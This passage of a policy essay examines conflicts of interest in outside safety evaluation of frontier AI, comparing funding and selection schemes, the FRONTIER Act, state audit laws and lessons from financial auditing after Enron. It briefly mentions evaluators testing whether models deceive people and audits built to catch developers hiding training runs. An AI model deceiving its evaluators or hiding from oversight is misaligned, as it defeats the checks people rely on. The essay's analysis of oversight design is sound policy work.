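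The comparison with oil companies is imperfect. The imaginary watchdog's donors would want it to say that oil is harmless, whereas many donors to AI evaluators support them because they think AI is dangerous. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the company's warning threshold, which would be odd for a captured watchdog. Donors who have invested in a developer and also fear its products have mixed motives, so it isn't obvious which way an evaluator would lean to please them. The conflict of interest is real, but it is a much weaker predictor of an evaluator's findings than a developer's fee.

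Evaluators could reduce the problem by asking large donors what they own in AI companies and publishing the answers. They could also refuse money from anyone whose stake exceeds a certain size. But much of the wealth that people now give to AI safety came from AI, so a strict limit could cost some evaluators much of their funding. It would be hypocritical to demand such a limit without proposing other sources of funding.

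### Whether a shared belief is a conflict of interest

Critics of effective altruism have different worries. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", and suspects that the evaluators are too close to industry. Others object to the movement's convictions. On their view, evaluators who expect catastrophe may see signs of it everywhere, and so be too hard on developers rather than too soft.

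A conflict of interest requires a relationship or a stake, so a belief alone isn't one. A person who thinks that AI is dangerous gains only the satisfaction of being right when a test confirms it. A doctor who believes that smoking causes cancer has no conflict of interest when she examines a smoker's lungs. If every strong opinion counted as a conflict, people who are confident that AI is safe would also have to stand aside, and the remaining evaluators would mostly be people who had thought little about AI.

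An evaluator's belief can create a conflict of interest if her income depends on it. Suppose her donors pay her because they think catastrophe is likely. If she finds that a feared risk is small, she may lose her grant, her standing among colleagues and perhaps her next job. The test is what she would lose by reporting the opposite of what she expects. If she would lose income, and not just some pride, she has a conflict that she should disclose like any other.

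An evaluator's opinions can distort her work even when she has no stake in the result. If she expects models to deceive people, she may read an ambiguous reply as deceit, while an evaluator who thinks such fears are silly may read the same reply as a harmless mistake. This threatens impartiality, and the remedies for conflicts of interest don't work well against it. She can't sell a belief as she could sell shares, and disclosing it tells readers little about any particular test. Americans in the survey about economics papers trusted a finding less when it suited the author's politics, but they couldn't know whether it deserved less trust.

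It helps more if evaluators write down, before a test begins, what result would count as deception and what result would change their minds. They can also give the same transcripts to someone with the opposite expectation, without revealing the first reader's scores. If the two readers agree, neither one's outlook explains the result. If they disagree, the evaluators can publish the transcripts on which the readers differ.

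The danger grows when all the evaluators hold the same view. Suppose four evaluators examine a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they share a theory of what dangerous models look like, and the flaw doesn't fit it, all four may miss it together, and the chance stays close to 20%. Hiring more evaluators from the same circle would then add much less protection than it seems to.

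Some evaluators come from other backgrounds. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many current tests focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would bring in examiners with a different outlook, though some people think their rivalry makes this unlikely. Neither kind of evaluator is neutral, because a contractor has clients to please and a rival has a product to sell, but their blind spots would differ from those of a safety non-profit. For now, developers decide which evaluators get access, and therefore how varied their evaluators' convictions are.

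## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

A developer usually has four powers over an evaluator: it chooses her, pays her, sets the scope of her work, and can end that work or decline to renew it. Most arguments about conflicts of interest concern payment, but a developer can give up that power and keep the other three, as OpenAI did in its pilot with Transluce.

The power to end the work probably affects what an evaluator reports the most, because her fear of losing the client depends on it. The scope of the evaluation deserves more attention than it gets. An evaluator who is allowed to test only the public version of a model can describe it honestly and still miss a more dangerous version that the company uses internally.

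Taking these powers from the developer means giving them to someone else, who will also have interests. There are five main proposals.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | The fund |
| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | Developers, through a set fee | The regulator | The regulator |
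| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The regulator's rules and the verifier's approved plan | The developer, by switching; the regulator, by revoking the licence |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer; the developer, by changing insurer |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government | The government |

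### A common fund

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection system known as TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies do something similar before their first disaster. Each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. The largest companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million.

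Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate very roughly that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million a year. Even the smallest contribution would cover both for one company.

A handful of developers could also start the fund without waiting for a legislature, which is its main advantage over the other schemes. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the first members and provide the first money. Anthropic already says it would prefer pooled funding. An evaluator who angered one developer would still get her next job from the fund.

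An evaluator paid from a shared fund would, however, depend on a single client. Suppose five developers each pay in $20 million a year. If one leaves over a report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and its director will remember that when he next awards a contract. The developers also share some interests. None of them wants a test that would delay every new model by six months, so they could agree to keep funding evaluators who don't propose one. An evaluator who loses a client under the present system can at least offer her services to a rival developer, but if the fund drops her, she may have no one else to work for.

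Koivula and Tlaie try to limit this danger by having an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They would also rotate evaluators after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. These protections are useful, but they don't stop a company from leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and contributions paid several years in advance would prevent it for a while.

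A fund also can't force a developer to give evaluators access. If it offered to send METR to a company for a year at no charge, the company could decline or let METR see only one model. Unless members promise access when they join, the fund takes over two of the four powers, but the developer keeps much of its control over the scope and length of the work. Members should also agree that evaluators will send each report to the fund and the developer at the same time, because a developer that gets the report first can press for changes before anyone else sees the original.

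### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A regulator could assign an evaluator to each developer, using its own judgment or drawing lots among qualified candidates. The developer would pay a set fee to the regulator, which would pass it on to the evaluator. The evidence for assignment is stronger than for any of the other schemes, because it was part of a package of reforms in Gujarat that cut false pollution readings by about 80%.

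Choosing evaluators by lottery is particularly good at preventing a developer from shopping for a lenient one. If two of ten qualified organisations are lenient, an annual lottery assigns the developer one of them only one year in five on average, whereas a developer free to choose could pick one every year. Being lenient would also no longer win those two organisations business, so they may become stricter.

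Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work, because it may get them reappointed. They warn that this is more a potential benefit of public appointment than the usual practice, since many publicly appointed auditors have their own conflicts of interest, such as consulting work they do at the same time. Public tendering is also slow to adapt, a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

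The hardest problem is finding enough evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised frontier safety evaluation across non-profits and government institutes. A lottery works for pollution auditors because most of them can measure a chimney's emissions, but AI evaluators have different skills, and a biosecurity group can't stand in for a team that looks for deception in a model's reasoning. Suppose four organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If one has consulted for the developer, another has just hired two of the developer's former managers and a third is fully booked, only one is left for the lottery.

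A regulator could avoid some of these problems by drawing lots only for the lead evaluator and letting it hire the specialists. Brundage and colleagues already expect most audits to need a lead organisation and several subcontractors. The lead could serve for three or four years, long enough to learn how the company works. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. This would add evaluators who don't depend on developers for a living, although some will hope to work for one after they graduate.

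The new conflict of interest involves the regulator. Because it decides who is qualified, evaluators have a reason to please it, even if a lottery decides every assignment. A regulator that has approved a developer's safety plan may not welcome an evaluator who says the plan is poor. The regulator could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for entering the pool and publicly explaining each removal.

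### Licensed verifiers who compete for business

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to its standards. Current bills call these regulators independent verification organisations. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a similar system, which he likens to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation.

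Supporters say governments are bad at writing rules for a technology they understand less well than the companies do. A statute that requires a particular test may be out of date before it takes effect. A private verifier can replace the test next week, and has to keep up if a competitor invents a better one. Fathom argues that legislators should set one public standard, let verifiers compete on how to check it, and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work turns out badly.

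The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July. It would require the largest developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment of their models, including those they use only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would have to report on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

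Reports would go to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. This is one of the bill's best provisions, because the developer couldn't negotiate changes to a finding before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether a second verifier gets the same result. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

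But each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a key design flaw, because it gives verifiers a financial reason to relax their standards. Suppose two verifiers each charge $5 million. The strict one usually asks for three months of extra safety work before a release, and the lenient one asks for one month. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million in sales, choosing the lenient verifier saves it $200 million. That is 40 times the fee, so the developer would save money by choosing the lenient verifier even if the strict one charged nothing.

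Competition would therefore improve the verifiers' methods only if the government could stop them from competing on leniency. The FRONTIER Act gives it some power to do this. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a material change compromises the verifier's independence from the AI industry. She must also revoke it if models that the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That exception is clever because it rewards verifiers for documenting the problems they find.

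This threat may work less well in practice, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years. The government may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only three verifiers hold licences and one serves two of the largest developers, revoking its licence would leave both developers without the assessment the law requires.

The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. One reason to limit liability, as Brundage and colleagues point out, is that auditors have far less capital than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity removes much of what a careless verifier stands to lose, so the risk of losing its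 licence becomes its main incentive to be careful.

Some state schemes would give developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier, because they attach legal protection to certification. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from liability.

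Legislators could keep the competition over methods without letting developers choose their verifiers. Verifiers would still compete for licences, and a lottery or a regulator would then match them to developers. A more modest change would let developers choose a verifier but require the regulator's consent to dismiss or replace it.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance, which would require each developer to insure itself against the harm its models might cause. The insurer would need to know how likely that harm is, so it would hire evaluators and use their findings to set the premium and the conditions of cover. The developer would ultimately pay for the evaluation, but the evaluator would work for an insurer that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

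Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year, so it should expect to pay out $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at only 0.5%, the insurer might charge a premium of $8 million and lose an average of $12 million a year. If an alarmist evaluator puts it at 5%, the insurer will ask for more than $50 million and lose the customer to a competitor. The insurer therefore has a more direct interest in an accurate estimate than anyone else in these schemes. Brundage and colleagues also think this would make insurers natural clients for auditors.

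But insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay for. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the local accidents that motor insurers deal with. One flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A disaster could also cause losses much larger than any policy would cover.

Suppose a disaster would cause $300 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of this disaster by one in a thousand is worth $300 million a year to the public, but only $1 million to the insurer. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it. Insurers would therefore be good at making developers prevent moderate, recurring harms such as fraud or faulty software, but much less reliable for the catastrophes that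 most frontier evaluation is about. A government could cover losses above the policy limit, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that the insurer had little reason to examine.

Insurers would also have a conflict of interest. An insurer wants to know everything that is wrong with a model before it sells a policy. Once it has sold one, it pays if victims win in court, so it may not want them to see the evaluator's report. It also has a commercial reason to keep good risk data from its competitors. A law that relied on insurers would have to specify which findings they must publish or send to a regulator. Otherwise, the evaluations could be accurate but never reach the public.

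An insurer cares only about harm that its customer would have to pay for, so if courts rarely hold developers liable, premiums will be low however dangerous the models are. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clearer liability rules alongside any insurance scheme.

### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and a legislature can give it a right of entry that no private evaluator has. Its staff can hold security clearances, which they may need to test whether a model helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

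Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries, including those for aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, or the audits involved sensitive information. The comparison covers few cases and describes what governments do, so it doesn't prove that public auditing works better.

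They recommend dividing the work for AI as well. Public bodies would take part directly in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that require partial or full access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, would audit security and company governance and run the tests that need only ordinary access to a model. This seems sensible because it uses scarce public staff where independence and secrecy matter most.

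Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might still need hundreds of those staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the American center has substantially less. Governments would have to compete with the developers to hire these people.

The main objection to government evaluators is political pressure. A minister who is courting a developer's investment can narrow an institute's scope, delay its report or cut its budget. A government can also press for a harsh evaluation to punish a company that has criticised it. Officials who resist have no other employer to turn to, while a private evaluator might at least find another client. Governments can interfere with another country's evaluators too, as the White House did when it asked developers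 to hold back new models from Britain's institute.

A legislature could give the institute's director a fixed term, fund the institute through a levy that ministers can't vary from year to year, and require it to publish on a schedule. The publishing requirement would change current practice. Brundage and colleagues report that governments rarely publish their assessments, and that even the British institute, which shares more than most, shares a limited amount.

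### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these schemes because they consider the evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors too thin to recommend one. They call research on alternatives urgent and say the field should make progress by the end of 2026. Their paper has dozens of contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

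The paper instead sets out safeguards that could apply whoever pays. An auditor's fee shouldn't depend on her findings, and her firm should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. People should wait before moving between developers and auditors. Public registers should list auditors' financial ties, and standard contracts should make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms.

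Because the field is small, some compromises are necessary. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company she audits. Other team members may own some if they disclose them, because many experts have worked for developers and can't easily sell their shares. A recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but shouldn't lead the audit. The lead auditor would sign the findings, so that nobody could present someone else's work under her name.

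The paper also says that an audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning threshold is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose fees came equally from frontier developers would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15%, and ten to reach 10%. That many may not be available. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, although a firm could also stay under the usual one by taking other kinds of work.

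To enforce this, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects financial auditors. It would accredit AI auditors, examine their work and revoke the accreditation of those who fell short. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its board members, which would make it harder for any one government to control it.

The paper's best-known proposal is a set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions.

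| Level | Typical work | Independence terms | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with a little non-public information | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to model internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, a spread of clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
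| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access and authority to examine anything | Payment from someone other than the developer, stricter financial disclosure, an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies; probably government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

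At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what she can't see. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but a determined company could still hide a training run. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4, which the paper compares to the verification of arms-control treaties, should hold up even against a company with great resources that is trying to cheat.

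An audit's level reflects its depth more than who controls the auditor. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the developer may pay the auditor, and nothing in the terms stops it from choosing the auditor too. AAL-3 doesn't let the developer pay but doesn't clearly specify who selects the auditor. Only AAL-4 calls for independent selection. A free evaluation by a non-profit with no ties to the industry could therefore rank at AAL-1 because it was short, while one by a developer's regular contractor could reach AAL-2.

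This matters because the paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The delay is partly technical, since nobody yet has reliable tools for proving that a company has declared all its training runs. But changing who pays doesn't require new cryptography, so a developer could have an AAL-2 audit with AAL-3's payment rule today if someone set up a fund. Readers would benefit if audit reports stated the level of access and the source of payment separately.

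### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union currently comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model goes on the market, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

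The Code requires the developer to find an evaluator, and so lets the developer choose one. The allowance for a shortage is reasonable while evaluators are so scarce, but it could also give a reluctant developer an excuse. Brundage and colleagues mention no rule in the Code that takes control of payment away from the developer.

US states have legislated faster than Congress. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three main state laws.

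| Measure | Outside audit or verification | Who selects and pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | None required; developers must describe how they use third parties | No rule | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required; the same duty to describe | No rule | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly compliance audit | The developer | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
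| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yearly compliance audit | The developer | Federal bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, as well as the yearly audit | The developer, from a licensed list | Federal bill |

Illinois was the first state to make audits compulsory, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The audit report must also describe the auditor's conflicts of interest.

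These terms resemble the mediators' ban on contingent fees. They don't stop the prospect of future work from influencing an auditor, because the developer can still replace one who displeases it. It is also unclear how they would treat a company like Accenture. Shares in the developer would clearly count as a "financial interest", but a joint business that sells the developer's products might not, unless a court or the state attorney general read that phrase broadly.

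The audit is also limited to checking whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own published safety plan. A developer with a weak plan could follow it and pass. The developer receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Under the Senate text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), even the state attorney general sees the redacted version.

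The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rules on fees and financial interests. The Act's licensed verifiers would have the more important job of judging whether the safety plan is good enough, and the government could see their unredacted reports. Yet the bill's section on verifiers has no rule about their fees or about when a developer may dismiss them. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. Those regulations could require rotation or restrict dismissal, or they could require little more than disclosure. A federal watchdog would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

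OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026) calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*.

The bill went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). For now, federal review of new models relies on a voluntary process that President Trump set up by executive order in June.

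If Congress passes the bill, it may displace the audit requirement that Illinois has already enacted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that states could no longer impose their own third-party audit duties on frontier developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would then be unable to try assigning auditors by lot or paying them from a levy.

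## What restored trust in financial auditors

Every company on an American stock exchange must have its accounts audited, and the company pays the auditor. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress changed most other parts of this arrangement, but companies still pay their auditors. Financial audit is therefore a good test of whether other safeguards can make an examiner reliable when it is paid by the company it examines.

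### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust an auditor who doesn't deserve it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture from March 2009, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which is other people's response to someone, from trustworthiness, which depends on that person's honesty, competence and reliability. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions when they should have been more wary, and some parents put their children at risk by distrusting the measles vaccine. The aim should therefore be to match trust to trustworthiness.

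O'Neill thinks a system of accountability should give people a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Some systems do neither. She describes medical consent forms that protect doctors from liability but are so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. She thinks a form of audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

Suppose 20 of every 100 AI models are dangerous, and a company is willing to use half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. Evaluators then give all of them a badge, which raises the share the company will use to 80%. It will now use 16 dangerous models instead of 10. It will also use 24 more safe ones, which is a real benefit, but one serious accident could outweigh it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly built system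 of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that its finance chief ran. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had audited Enron since the 1980s and approved its accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Memos that congressional investigators later released show that Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron, a risky client. They noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen stopped him working on Enron's account.

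Andersen's Houston office shredded documents as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

Auditors were supposed to check each other through peer review, a system the profession ran and paid for. Another firm inspected each large auditor every three years. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte.

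### What Congress changed

Another of Andersen's clients, the telephone company WorldCom, then admitted to an even larger fraud, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks. A committee of directors with no other paid role in the company now appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work.

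The audit committee is part of the company, but it represents shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false. Through it, people who rely on an audit have something like a mediation party's right to refuse. A similar committee at an AI developer would protect outsiders less well, because shareholders may profit from an early release that puts other people at risk.

The Act also bars auditors from selling most other services to a company they audit. They can't keep its books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit. They may still give it tax advice if its audit committee approves. Separate rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbid most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client. A joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would probably disqualify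 an accounting firm from auditing its partner.

The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years. Their firm can stay indefinitely, so the company's fees are worth as much to the firm as before, though less to the partners.

Under a rule set by Congress, an audit firm loses the right to audit a company if someone who worked on that company's audit becomes its chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs within a year. The penalty falls on the whole firm, so the employee's colleagues have a reason to watch for conflicts that she might prefer to ignore. A strict copy of this rule would cause problems in AI, where disqualifying one evaluator organisation could remove a quarter of the qualified candidates.

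Finally, the Act replaced peer review with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC oversees the board, and public companies provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of audits and the firm's system of quality control, and they can demand the auditor's working papers. The board can fine a firm or stop it from auditing public companies.

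If PCAOB inspectors criticise a firm's quality control, the board keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. In September 2026 the board published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The deadline gives firms a reason to fix problems even when no client has noticed them.

### Whether investors believed the accounts more

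Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether the new inspections made accounts more believable. A company's shares usually rise when it reports a higher profit than analysts expected, but they should rise less if investors doubt the figure. A stronger reaction to the same surprise therefore suggests that investors find the accounts more credible.

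The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and moved to full inspections in 2004. The researchers compared 4,289 companies with large American auditors against 579 foreign companies whose shares also traded in the United States. The foreign companies faced the same markets and many of the same new laws, but the PCAOB wasn't yet inspecting their auditors.

Before the inspections, if a company with $100 shares beat its annual profit forecast by $1 a share, its share price would have risen by about $3.70 over three days. After the inspections, it would have risen by about $4.40, nearly a fifth more. The change was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones.

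The board took three years to inspect all the small auditors, so Gipper and colleagues could run a second test, comparing clients of auditors already inspected with clients of those still waiting. In this test, the reaction rose by about 28%. However, the sample was much smaller, at 1,338 yearly observations, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies.

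In those years, executives also had to start certifying their accounts personally, and larger companies had to have their internal financial controls audited. But the effect was at least as large among small companies exempt from the audit of controls. It was also no larger among Andersen's former clients, which had the most to prove and so should have improved the most if the Enron scandal itself was the cause. Investors also traded more heavily when companies filed their annual reports, which fits the same explanation.

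Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser. They disclosed this on the first page, and the board didn't fund the study. Their data are public and they offer their programs on request, so a sceptical reader can repeat the analysis, unlike most readers of an AI evaluation.

The researchers compared inspection with the old system of peer review, so thoroughly reformed peer review might have worked as well. They didn't weigh the costs of inspection, and they accept that they can't fully rule out a joint effect with the rest of the Act. More importantly, share prices measure investors' trust, which can be misplaced. Investors who put money behind a profit figure have good reason to judge it carefully, but they still believed Enron's figures in 2000.

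Some evidence suggests that audits themselves improved. The first inspections found quality control problems at all four of the largest firms. Gipper and colleagues also cite a large study in which PCAOB inspections led auditors to check companies' internal controls better.

### What inspectors still find

More than twenty years later, the inspectors still find many poor audits. Their most serious common finding is that an auditor approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. The latest reports on the six largest firms appeared in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with this defect, by year of inspection:

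| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so these figures overstate how often an ordinary audit is defective. A defective audit also doesn't mean the accounts were false. Across the 312 audits behind the 2025 figures, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), the profession's own body, counted only one that led a company to correct its published accounts. An auditor who skips a check will usually get away with it, because most companies' figures are roughly right anyway.

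Inspectors keep finding the same weaknesses in audits. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common failures were in testing the client's estimates and the data and reports that auditors relied on. Inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024, often in how auditors checked revenue and cash flow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Audits of brokerage firms had a higher failure rate, at 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

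Audit inspection results appear to be improving in the United States. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 PCAOB staff report that found improvement across a broad range of firms. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey of audit regulators in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

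CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the American figures may have fallen because the PCAOB has become more lenient. It calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance alone would produce so large a fall about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the Trump administration's SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and forced it to cut its budget and staff.

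Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to dispute it with the board, after which they can appeal to the SEC. The Big Four's reports all had the same date in 2025, but their 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks. The blog suggests this may be because some firms got findings removed, but says it is speculating about a process the law keeps secret.

The board punished fewer auditors after its chair left in July 2025. It completed 28 disciplinary actions over audits that year before the departure and five after it, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The drop doesn't prove that inspectors also became more lenient, since a new chair may prefer different cases.

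The rate had also changed a lot before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022. Worse audits would raise the rate, but so would stricter inspectors or a riskier selection of audits to inspect, and outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart. If audits really have improved, companies should need to correct their accounts less often over the next few years.

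A compulsory levy would protect an inspector of AI evaluators from the industry, but not from the government that sets the levy. Companies can't refuse to pay the PCAOB's fee, yet Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget still fell by 9% in a year.

### How far AI evaluation resembles audit

Financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules. An auditor and a company may disagree about whether to count a sale this year or next, but both know which rules to consult. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules for how many tests are enough or which result makes a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still described standards for this work as "emerging" in May. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which results should prevent a release.

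*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body that would test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC oversees. Without a public regulator above it, an AI version would look more like the peer review that Andersen passed.

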